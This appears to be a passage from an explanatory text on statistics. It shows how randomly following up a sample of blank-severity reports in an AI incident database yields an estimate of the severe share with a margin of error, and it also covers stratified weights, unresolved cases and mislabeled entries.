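3. Count the severe incidents. Suppose there are 24, or 30% of the sample. Each sampled report represents five blank ones, so about 120 of the 400 were severe.
4. Add the 85 reports already recorded as severe. The total is 205 out of 1,000, or 20.5%.

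The 95% margin of error comes only from the choice of the 80 reports:

margin = 1.96 × m × √[b(1 − b)/n × (1 − n/M)]

Here m is the share of reports left blank (0.4), b is the severe share in the sample (0.3), n is the number investigated (80) and M is the number of blank reports (400). The last bracket reduces the margin because a fifth of the blanks are now known. The margin is 3.6 percentage points, so the interval is about 17% to 24%.

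This range is far narrower than the worst-case range of 8.5% to 48.5%, and it does not depend on any assumption about why the fields were blank. In this example, it excludes both the complete-case figure of 14.2% and the missing-at-random figure of 13.0%. The odds multiplier k, which an analyst would otherwise have to guess, works out to about 3.4.

The regulator considering an audit programme still can't be sure that the severe share is above 20%, because 20% lies inside the interval. But a mistake could now cost much less. If the regulator runs the programme and the true share is at the bottom of the interval, the regret is about $3 million, compared with $11.5 million at the bottom of the worst-case range.

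Larger samples narrow the interval, but each further reduction requires more investigations:

| Blank reports investigated | Margin if 30% are severe |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7.8 points |
| 40 | 5.4 points |
| 80 | 3.6 points |
| 160 | 2.2 points |
| 400 | 0 |

These margins apply only to the 1,000 reports. If the reports were a random sample from a larger set of incidents, the margin with 80 investigations would be about 4.4 points.

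#### Why the sample has to be random

Investigators may prefer to pursue the reports that look worst. Suppose they follow up on 80 alarming reports out of 400 with blank severity fields and find that 40 were severe. If they applied that rate to all 400, they would estimate a severe share of 28.5%, which is probably too high. Without that assumption, they know only that 125 incidents were severe and 320 are still blank, so the severe share could be anywhere from 12.5% to 44.5%.

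Investigators can follow up on a larger share of blank reports in some groups than in others if they choose reports at random within each group and weight the results accordingly. Suppose they investigate 25 of the 50 blank official reports and find 10 severe incidents, then investigate 55 of the 350 blank news reports and find 14. Each sampled official report represents two blanks, and each sampled news report represents about 6.4. The estimated total is 10 × 2 + 14 × 6.4, or about 109 severe incidents among the blanks, and the estimated severe share of all 1,000 reports is 19.4%. Ignoring the weights would give 20.5%.

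#### When the investigation fails

Investigators may be unable to resolve some of the 80 reports. Suppose they find that 24 were severe and 46 were not, but can't classify the other 10. Dropping those 10 would give 24 out of 70, or 34%, and a severe share of 22.2% for the full table. This assumes that the unresolved incidents resemble the resolved ones, which is doubtful if a company has settled the worst cases in secret.

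Worst-case bounds work here too. If none of the 10 unresolved reports was severe, the estimate is 20.5%. If all of them were, 34 of the 80 were severe and the estimate is 25.5%. The range is 5 percentage points wide because 40% of all reports were blank and one-eighth of the sample is unresolved (0.4 × 0.125). Including sampling uncertainty, the interval is about 17.5% to 28.8%, which is wider than before but still much more informative than the original range.

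Investigators should spend more on the 10 difficult cases, for example by having a regulator use its legal powers to obtain records, rather than replace them with easier ones. Replacing them would hide the problem, because the sample would then contain only incidents that leave good evidence. If some cases still cannot be resolved, the report should state how many and why.

No AI incident database appears to have published a follow-up sample of this kind. The main obstacle is probably access, since volunteer editors cannot compel a company to share its logs. A regulator could require developers to answer questions about a small number of randomly chosen incidents each year. This would take developers much less work than reconstructing every incomplete record, and they could not choose which incidents to explain.

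The same method can detect disguised blanks and invented answers among fields that look complete. Suppose investigators also check 50 of the 515 reports marked "not severe" and find that 2 were severe. That would suggest about 21 mislabeled severe incidents, enough to raise the severe share by 2 percentage points. The estimate would be rough because it rests on only two cases, but the database's editors would know they need to check more of the completed fields.
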